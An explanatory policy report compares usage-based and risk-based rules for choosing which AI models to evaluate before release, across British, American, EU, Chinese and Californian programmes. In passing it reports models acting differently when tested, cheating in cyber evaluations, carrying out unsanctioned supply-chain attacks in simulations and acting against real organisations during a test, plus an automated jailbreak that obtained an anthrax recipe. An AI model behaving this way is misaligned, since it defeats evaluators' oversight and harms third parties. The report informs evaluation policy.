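# Choosing which AI systems to evaluate before release: by number of users or by risk

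## What pre-deployment evaluation is and why programmes must choose

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it. Evaluators give the system questions, tasks or staged situations, and judge from its responses how much harm it could do and how well its safeguards would hold. Developers, government institutes and a few independent organisations do this work, mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. The results can lead a developer to strengthen safeguards, restrict access or delay a release.

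A thorough evaluation takes weeks of work by people who are hard to hire, and developers release more systems than those people can examine. Every programme therefore has a selection rule, a criterion for deciding which systems to evaluate, even if nobody has written it down. A programme could start with the systems that will have the most users or with those that could do the worst damage, and these can be quite different systems.

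### What evaluators test

A capability test measures what a system can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the methods used by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The cheapest is a set of questions whose answers a second model grades against a rubric written by domain experts. In an agent evaluation, the system gets software tools and a task with many steps, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, so that a script can score success. In expert red teaming, specialists interact with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. Uplift studies, which are slower still, compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

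Tests of behaviour check whether a system does things nobody asked it to do. For example, a September 2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of posts, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits meant to stop users from misusing an AI system's capabilities. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a safeguard test at AISI. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest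 ChatGPT.

Capabilities and safeguards need separate tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. AISI therefore asks for a version of the model without refusals as well as the version meant for the public. Developers also frequently give the American institute, CAISI, models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

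These evaluations do not certify that a system is safe. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside evaluator to declare a system safe, and two years later the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* were hardly more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts the results among the best available evidence on the safety of these models, and there is probably little other evidence about a system that nobody has used yet.

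### Who does the testing

Developers test their own systems first and have the fullest access to them, but they also have a product to sell. They usually publish some results at release in a document called a system card, though NPR found that they can give little detail about how they reached those results.

Government institutes can add knowledge that companies lack, such as what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to do. The AI Security Institute, part of a British ministry, says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. It has no regulatory power, so this access depends on the developers' consent.

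The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records, but this report uses the older name. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from November, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and adds that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports.

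Independent evaluators make up the rest. NPR quotes an estimate that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Prominent nonprofits among them include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Their independence is limited because they need developers' goodwill to see an unreleased model. METR has disclosed that this dependence gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

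### Why capacity binds

Capacity here means the number and depth of evaluations that a programme can complete in a period. AISI's 2024 account sets out three depths, and a worrying result at one depth triggers evaluation at the next.

Light testing is automated. It covers many areas quickly, but with low accuracy and little confidence that the testers have seen the best the model can do. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, including quality checks and a report, takes one to two weeks. Standard testing follows if the light tests suggest a relevant gain over the best earlier models in an area of concern. Staff spend one to two weeks drawing out capabilities by hand and devising new attacks, with some expert red teaming. Elevated testing is for large jumps in capability or worrying findings from standard testing. It involves full expert red teaming, sometimes with an uplift study,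 and can take several weeks. AISI described the scheme as a work in progress and an ideal, so the durations are better read as planning figures than as a record of what happened.

They are enough for a rough calculation, which assumes a team of ten evaluators, each with 44 working weeks a year. Half of that time goes on writing tests, measuring how humans and older models perform on them, and maintaining software. This preparation counts because AISI designs and approves its tests before it receives a model. That leaves 220 person-weeks for evaluations. The table uses AISI's durations, taking "several weeks" as six and adding a few days to the standard depth for checks and reporting.

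| Depth | Staff and time per system | Person-weeks per system | Systems a year if the team did only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 people, 1.5 weeks | 3 | 73 |
| Standard | 4 people, 2.5 weeks | 10 | 22 |
| Elevated | 6 people, 6 weeks | 36 | 6 |

A real programme mixes evaluations of different depths. Thirty light evaluations use 90 person-weeks, eight standard ones use 80 and one elevated one uses 36, for a total of 206 of the 220 person-weeks available in a year. A team twice the size could complete 60 light evaluations, 16 standard ones and two elevated ones.

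Actual output suggests that even this is generous. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that one of the largest teams in the world had tested more than 30 models after about two years of work, or roughly 15 a year. The comparison is loose because AISI's staff also do a great deal of research, and one model may need separate tests for cyber attack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including tests of models already on the market.

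The annual total also doesn't account for timing. A pre-deployment evaluation has to fit between the day the developer hands over the model and the day of release, and outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation. In that time the team of ten could finish a light evaluation. It might complete the tests for a standard one and write the report after the release, but it could not complete an elevated one. If three developers chose the same fortnight, the team could staff two standard evaluations and one light one, which would occupy all ten people.

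SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra because it had little time. OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the US government access up to 30 days before release, which is still too short for a six-week evaluation. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though how close the resemblance must be is an open question.

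Meanwhile, a single good evaluation is getting more expensive. Agents often do better when they can use more computing power on a task, and AISI's 2026 work found that raising the usual caps changes the capability that a test measures. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Evaluations also take more staff time. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's red team once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safety rules across the board), but needed several hours some model generations later. This is a good sign for safeguards, but it makes them slower to test. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model got its score. In 2026, after agents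 in one of its routine cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, the institute had to tighten the security of its testing environment. Better tools save some of this time and money. For example, AISI released one that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

More money would help, and CAISI has the most obvious room to grow. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its funding has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, though the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Staff are also scarce. AISI pays at most £145,000 below its senior ranks, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated at the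 end of September 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. More money would also do little to shorten each evaluation. It pays for more evaluations at the same time, but an uplift study with human volunteers still takes weeks.

### Two ways to choose, and what each leaves out

A town's only food inspector, who has time to visit 20 of its 200 restaurants each year, could choose the 20 busiest. The equivalent in AI testing is a *usage rule*, under which the programme first evaluates the systems with the most expected users or uses. The inspector could instead choose restaurants that serve raw oysters or bottle their own vegetables, however few people eat there. The equivalent is a *risk rule*, under which the programme first evaluates the systems it judges most likely to enable or cause severe harm.

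The busy restaurant has a large *reach*. An AI model's reach is the number of people who interact directly with it in a given period, like the number of diners in a month. It is harder to measure than it sounds. Reach matters because much of the damage is *ordinary harm*, which occurs at a small rate per user in normal use and grows with the number of users. This could be an upset stomach from undercooked chicken at the restaurant, or wrong advice about a medicine from a chatbot. If the advice injures one user in 100,000, the same fault causes ten injuries among a million users and a thousand among a hundred million.

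A *severe event* is a rare, large harm that a single user or a single system could bring about. An oyster bar, for example, may poison nobody for ten years and then put a whole wedding party in hospital. In AI, governments worry about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, for which one capable and ill-intentioned user would be enough. An evaluator learns very little about such events by multiplying a small rate of harm by the number of users.

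The inspector leaves 180 kitchens unvisited whichever list she chooses. Those kitchens and the illness they cause are her *coverage gap*. An AI programme's coverage gap is the systems its selection rule leaves untested and the harm from those systems. Choosing by number of users leaves a different gap from choosing by risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. A ranking by number of users would put Mythos near the bottom because it had no public users, but AISI tested it and published its findings six days after the announcement.

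A food inspector can count the diners in an open restaurant and look up last year's complaints, but an AI system has no users before release. Evaluators have to forecast its reach from the developer's plans and how earlier products fared. The developer can quickly make that forecast wrong by making the model free or building it into a popular app.

Risk must also be forecast, because the programme has to guess which systems are dangerous before deciding which to test. In its first year, AISI relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of capability, and acknowledged that this could miss systems that pose a risk. A light test of every candidate would give a better guess, but AISI lists as an open question how often models pass light tests when deeper ones would flag them. Its later finding about capped computing power suggests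 that light tests tend to make models look safer than they are. Risk can also change after release, when a developer connects the model to new tools or lets customers train it further, or when outsiders find a better way to draw out its capabilities.

Developers can discover a bad forecast of use within weeks of release by counting the system's users, but a bad forecast of severe risk may go unnoticed for years. A long period without serious incidents is to be expected whether the judgement was sound or lucky.

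## The selection rules that programmes and laws use now

The British and American testing programmes use versions of a risk rule, selecting the most capable models or those with a particular dangerous skill. Both programmes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so even the model they rank highest may go untested. Usage rules appear mostly in laws, which require a company to assess its own product once it has more than a set number of users. Other laws apply based on the computing power behind a model or its developer's revenue.

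### AISI's published criteria

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first selection criteria in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers. It wrote that it would choose models by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities, "using inputs such as compute used for training, as well as expected accessibility" (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

Expected accessibility presumably meant how easily people could get hold of a system. AISI didn't define the term, but promised to consider openly released systems as well as those behind access controls. Accessibility differs from reach, because an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is highly accessible even if only a few hundred people run it. Still, of AISI's 2024 criteria, accessibility is the closest to a measure of use.

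AISI did not weight the two inputs, so it was unclear whether a very capable model for a few hundred approved customers would rank above or below a somewhat weaker one for a hundred million people. AISI called both inputs proxies and meant to replace them with more rigorous estimates. Its definition of advanced AI also included narrow models that could do harm in one field. These usually take less computing power to train, so a ranking by compute would tend to place them low.

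By October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had changed how it described its selection criteria. It wrote that it had spent its first year on systems "likely to match or surpass the current state of the art" in general-purpose capabilities. It still used training compute to estimate which systems these were, but its criteria no longer included accessibility or narrow models. AISI now wanted to test the systems from which it would learn most about where the frontier was heading. That makes sense for an institute whose job is to inform a government, but the most instructive system isn't always the most harmful. Testing the product of the third company to reach a given level of capability adds little to what AISI knows, though that product may do more damage than the first two if its safeguards are worse.

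AISI also hoped to develop a method for spotting systems with "concerning capability jumps", and it has recently described its testing in similar terms. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A jump is measured against the best earlier model from any company, so a company that catches up with its rivals six months late hasn't produced one, even if its model reaches far more people than theirs did.

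### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In the United States, CAISI starts from a list of the five companies with which it has testing agreements. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials can do some of the testing in classified settings.

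Neither report mentions a criterion for choosing among the five companies' models. The stated concern is national security, which suggests selection by risk, but Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former director for cyber policy at the White House, wrote that CAISI would have to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

The list is a crude substitute for ranking models by capability. These five companies build many of the most capable closed models (those whose parameters the developer doesn't release), but the list covers their minor releases as well as their major ones and leaves out strong models from other developers. Meta was not on it in June 2026. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others already did.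 A usage rule would have put Meta near the top, because it builds its assistant into apps with billions of users.

Outsiders soon learned even less about CAISI's choices. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

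### The June 2026 order and its classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

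The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public may get it later. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the law firm Jenner & Block, report in *New AI Executive Order* that the review period was longer, at 90 days, before the final version. They also stress that companies can choose when and how to take part. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

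This rule is unusual in selecting models by risk alone, regardless of how many users they have. It replaces the compute thresholds of earlier American policy with a test of cyber skill, which should select a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a huge one that isn't. However, officials need access to the model to rank it, whereas they could apply a compute threshold using the developer's training records. They also can't run the test unless the developer asks for it.

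The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The voluntary framework that officials drew up to carry out the order may be broader. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Biology could count as a national security risk, but the same people said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

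The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, so a company may not know whether its next model is covered. Companies with less advanced systems appear likely to be left out. Smaller developers have objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight so that outsiders can question it.

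There is a decent argument for some of this secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well or badly on them. But a programme can keep its tests secret and still disclose which models it plans to test. AI Safety Institute staff kept their methods confidential in 2024 to prevent manipulation, but they published the criteria for choosing models.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they don't depend on developers for money. Some outside check seems worth the extra time, because a misplaced threshold could otherwise remain for years. CBS News found that neither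 the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part, so outsiders can't count how many models the agencies have reviewed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did volunteer that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

### Whose open-weight models are exempt

The exception for open-weight models comes from the unpublished framework, not the executive order. What is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House meetings in August 2026. Press accounts differ on whose models the exception covers.

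Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that open-weight models "made by US companies" were exempt. The Axios account does not limit the exemption to US companies. If covered models must be closed-source, the framework excludes every open-weight model, whoever made it. SmarterX, which publishes an AI podcast, relays a Reuters report that named Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that would go untested, and a Bloomberg report that found Chinese open-weight models appeared to be exempt too.

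The broad reading is probably right. It follows from the definition, and the narrower reports are compatible with it, since American open-weight models are among those exempt. Some reporters may have mentioned only American companies because those were the ones being briefed.

The exemption changes little for Chinese developers. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the advanced open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The administration has considered other measures for those models, including trade restrictions and conditions on American companies that host them. The exemption matters more for American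 developers of open-weight models, who might otherwise have submitted them.

Exempting open-weight models is odd for a rule based on risk. A company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Finding a problem after release is therefore less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. However, evaluators don't need permission to test an open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The government could also add open models later, according to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

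### What has changed since September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but didn't give it to AISI. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told the parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. GPT-6 Astra was released at about the same time, and AISI tested it before release.

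Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It isn't clear that the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Mint says Anthropic apparently followed the request, while ITPro treats the two as separate setbacks for AISI, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given no explanation.

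Even a request to wait could have prevented most of AISI's evaluations. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the developer releases its model the next morning, a tester second in the queue has no time before release. To avoid this, the developer would have to delay its product or let both governments test at once.

The US reversed course within weeks. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI was by then evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's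 Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan, when asked how lasting the access was, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

That autumn, AISI lost its access through a decision in Washington and regained it through lobbying and a royal summit. Its ranking of models could have stayed the same throughout.

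On 29 September the US president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the accord could shape what people expect even of companies that didn't sign. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

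The accord's signatories are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Nvidia were not among CAISI's five partners in May, while Microsoft is a CAISI partner but didn't sign the accord. An auditor hired by the company it audits is a weaker check than a government tester, though perhaps better placed to see what happens inside the company between releases.

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It has a 120-day deadline and has told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports could eventually help evaluators decide what to test, but they come after something has gone wrong. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the renamed CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. People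 outside the government can now hardly tell who chooses the models for American testing.

### The European Union: compute first, users second

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it selects models mainly by training compute. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is close to AISI's wording of October 2024. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

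A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is below the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would take 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than three times the threshold. The developer can calculate this before training begins, so the rule can apply long before release. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

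The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in the class. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

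Reaching 10,000 registered users satisfies one criterion on the Commission's list, but it isn't a second automatic threshold, because the Commission still has to decide about the model as a whole. Since this criterion counts registered users, this part of the Act is likely to cover models already on the market.

The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The Act's preamble says developers should do this particularly before first putting the model on the market. Developers may do the testing themselves, and no official has to see the model before release. The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 51 therefore determines which developers must test their own models, while AISI uses its criteria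 to choose models it would like to test as an outside body.

The Act treats open-weight models almost the opposite way from the American framework. It exempts their developers from some paperwork, but only if the model is not in the systemic-risk class. If a Chinese or American open-weight model on the EU market was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer has the same duty to evaluate it as the developer of a closed model. The duty doesn't apply to models below the threshold, unless the Commission designates them, or to models that their developers don't offer in the EU.

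### Laws that count users or revenue

The EU's Digital Services Act has the clearest usage rule. It sets special duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their operators must assess risks every year and pay for an independent audit. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it, or a part of it such as a search function, counts as a platform or search engine.

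This rule can't select a new service before its first release. The Act does, however, require an operator already above the threshold to assess the risks before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. A company that built a new AI assistant into a very large social network could therefore have to assess the risks before launch, while a start-up with the same assistant would not have to.

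China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover products that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The government's December 2025 draft required a security assessment when a provider launched any such service, and another when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider carries out the assessment and sends a report to the provincial regulator.

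The European limit of 45 million monthly users is 450 times the Chinese draft's limit of 100,000. If a companion chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each month, a provider at the Chinese limit would expect one case a month, and a provider at the European limit would expect 450. The lower limit lets the regulator catch the problem sooner, but it also requires the regulator to read reports on many more services. The European rule was written for social networks and online shops, where the rate of harm may be different.

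Other laws set requirements based on company size. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue threshold.

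Revenue measures neither use nor risk, though it tends to be higher when a company has many paying customers. Legislators like revenue thresholds because large companies can afford lawyers and testers, and because the thresholds spare start-ups. But a laboratory with little income can use investors' money to train a dangerous model, and a revenue rule won't cover that laboratory until its sales reach the threshold.

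### How far access decides who is tested

Suppose four developers plan releases in the same month. The first has a closed model that is the best in the world at finding security flaws, and will offer it to 50 companies. AISI's criteria and the American cyber threshold both give it top priority. The second is adding a chatbot based on two-year-old technology to a messaging app with 300 million users. Neither AISI's criteria nor the American threshold gives it much priority, although the Digital Services Act might apply to the app. The third is a Chinese company with an open-weight model that performs as well as frontier models. It meets AISI's criteria and, if the company offers it in Europe, the EU's, but the American framework doesn't cover it. The fourth has a companion app with two million users that runs on a small model. If the company operates in China, the Chinese rules are the only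 ones that clearly apply.

If the first developer declines to share its model, AISI can't compel it to, and the American order gives the NSA no power to do so either. The highest-ranked of the four systems would then go to its 50 customers tested only by its developer. Evaluators could at least download the Chinese model once it is released.

Something similar happened with Mythos 5.1. AISI had said it was interested in capability jumps, so a new version of Mythos would have been an obvious candidate for evaluation, but AISI did not receive it. Meta's position in June 2026 is another example, and Meta had far more users than most of the companies that had signed.

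Still, the voluntary programmes probably test many of the models that a risk rule would choose. Developers have shared some of their most capable systems, including Astra, Argon and the original Mythos, and the companies with agreements are mostly those at the frontier. A developer that expects criticism if a model later does harm also has a reason to offer its riskiest model first. The programmes can rank the models available to them, but they cannot add one that its developer withholds.

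| Rule | Trigger | Binding? | Evaluation before release? | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2024 | Estimated risk, from training compute and expected accessibility | No | Yes, if the developer gives access | Models judged low-risk; models withheld by their developers |
| AISI, since October 2024 | Likely to match or pass the state of the art; later, "capability jumps" | No | Yes, if the developer gives access | Narrow models; widely used models behind the frontier; withheld models |
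| CAISI agreements | Developer has signed; no criterion for models reported | No | Yes, by agreement | Unreleased models of companies that haven't signed |
| US order of June 2026 and its framework | Classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk | No | Yes, if the developer asks to take part | Open-weight models; less advanced systems; companies that stay away |
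| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission, which can weigh user numbers | Yes | Yes, by the developer | Smaller models that the Commission hasn't designated; models not offered in the EU |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Yes | Only for important new features of services already above the limit | New and smaller services; chatbots that aren't platforms or search engines |
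| China's rules on human-like AI services | Launch; also one million registered or 100,000 monthly users (figures from the 2025 draft) | Yes | Yes, by the provider (2025 draft) | AI products that don't imitate a human relationship |
| California SB 53, heaviest duties | More than 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Developer publishes its risk assessments at release; no outside test required | Developers with less revenue or smaller models |

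## Drawing up the list of candidates and deciding when to rank them

A selection rule can only rank the systems on a programme's list of candidates. A food inspector won't visit an unregistered supper club in someone's flat, whether she starts with the busiest kitchens or the riskiest. She knows which registered restaurants she has skipped and can visit one if a complaint comes in, but she doesn't know she has skipped the supper club. Similarly, a testing programme can't count an unlisted AI system when it estimates its coverage gap.

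Listing a system takes far less work than evaluating it. An entry needs a name, a developer, an expected release date and a rough idea of the system's capabilities and users, which one person could probably gather in a few hours. Even a light evaluation takes about three person-weeks. A programme can therefore list several times more systems than it can test, but it has to decide what counts as one entry and which kinds of system to include.

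### Models, versions and products

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which describe a model as part of a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that contained the model GPT-3.5.

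Listing models keeps the list short, and one capability test covers every product built on the same model. But a test of the model can miss faults that come from the rest of the product. Sun and colleagues describe AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the underlying model, because other components of the app had led the model to produce the material. Tests of the model alone might not have revealed the problem.

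Listing every product would cover such cases, but a great many apps can be built on one popular model. Most of their makers have no agreement with a testing programme, so evaluators would usually learn of an app from its launch announcement.

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer's later work on its own model never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). That rule is reasonable for legal duties, which continue to apply as the model changes, but on a testing list it would let a much stronger version keep the rank of a weaker one.

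Outsiders can't always tell which versions belong together. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviewed the training data summaries that the EU requires. It found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not establish whether Luna was the base model for Sol.

A workable compromise is one entry per model, with its versions and largest products listed underneath and ranked separately. Evaluators could then test the model's capabilities once and repeat only the safeguard tests for a product with new filters or many users. Developers with testing agreements could report new versions in advance. For other developers, the programme would have to rely on release notes, which often appear on the day of the change.

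### Modified and distilled models

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. They also distil models by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Either process can produce a system that behaves quite differently from anything the evaluators tested.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a language model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of its answers before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. If the people asking had acute symptoms, this change could cause a lot of ordinary harm, and an evaluation of the original model would not have revealed that risk.

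Modifying a model can also make it more capable without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or, with no extra training, use unusually large amounts of computing power when the model answers.

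Modified models are hard to include because there are so many of them. The European Commission deals with this by setting a high threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B. One-third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Epoch's estimate for the entire training of Mistral Large, so hardly any fine-tune will come close to the threshold.

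The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide what a programme should list. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) describes an alternative, which is to compare the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. This measures the change directly, whereas the amount of computing power or data used for fine-tuning is only an indirect sign of it. However, someone has to obtain both models and run the comparison.

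A programme could limit the work by listing modified models only if they have many users, or if the modifiers have removed safeguards or trained the models in a dangerous field. But it would rarely hear about these models before release, because few modifiers have agreements with evaluators and the EU's rule will produce few notifications. Download counts on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, show which modified models are popular, but only after people have started using them.

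### Open-weight releases

A programme should list open-weight models early because nobody can recall them once they are released. The American framework exempts these models, which makes early listing more important. Before release, evaluators need the developer's cooperation, and many developers are in countries whose companies have no agreement with either the British or the American institute.

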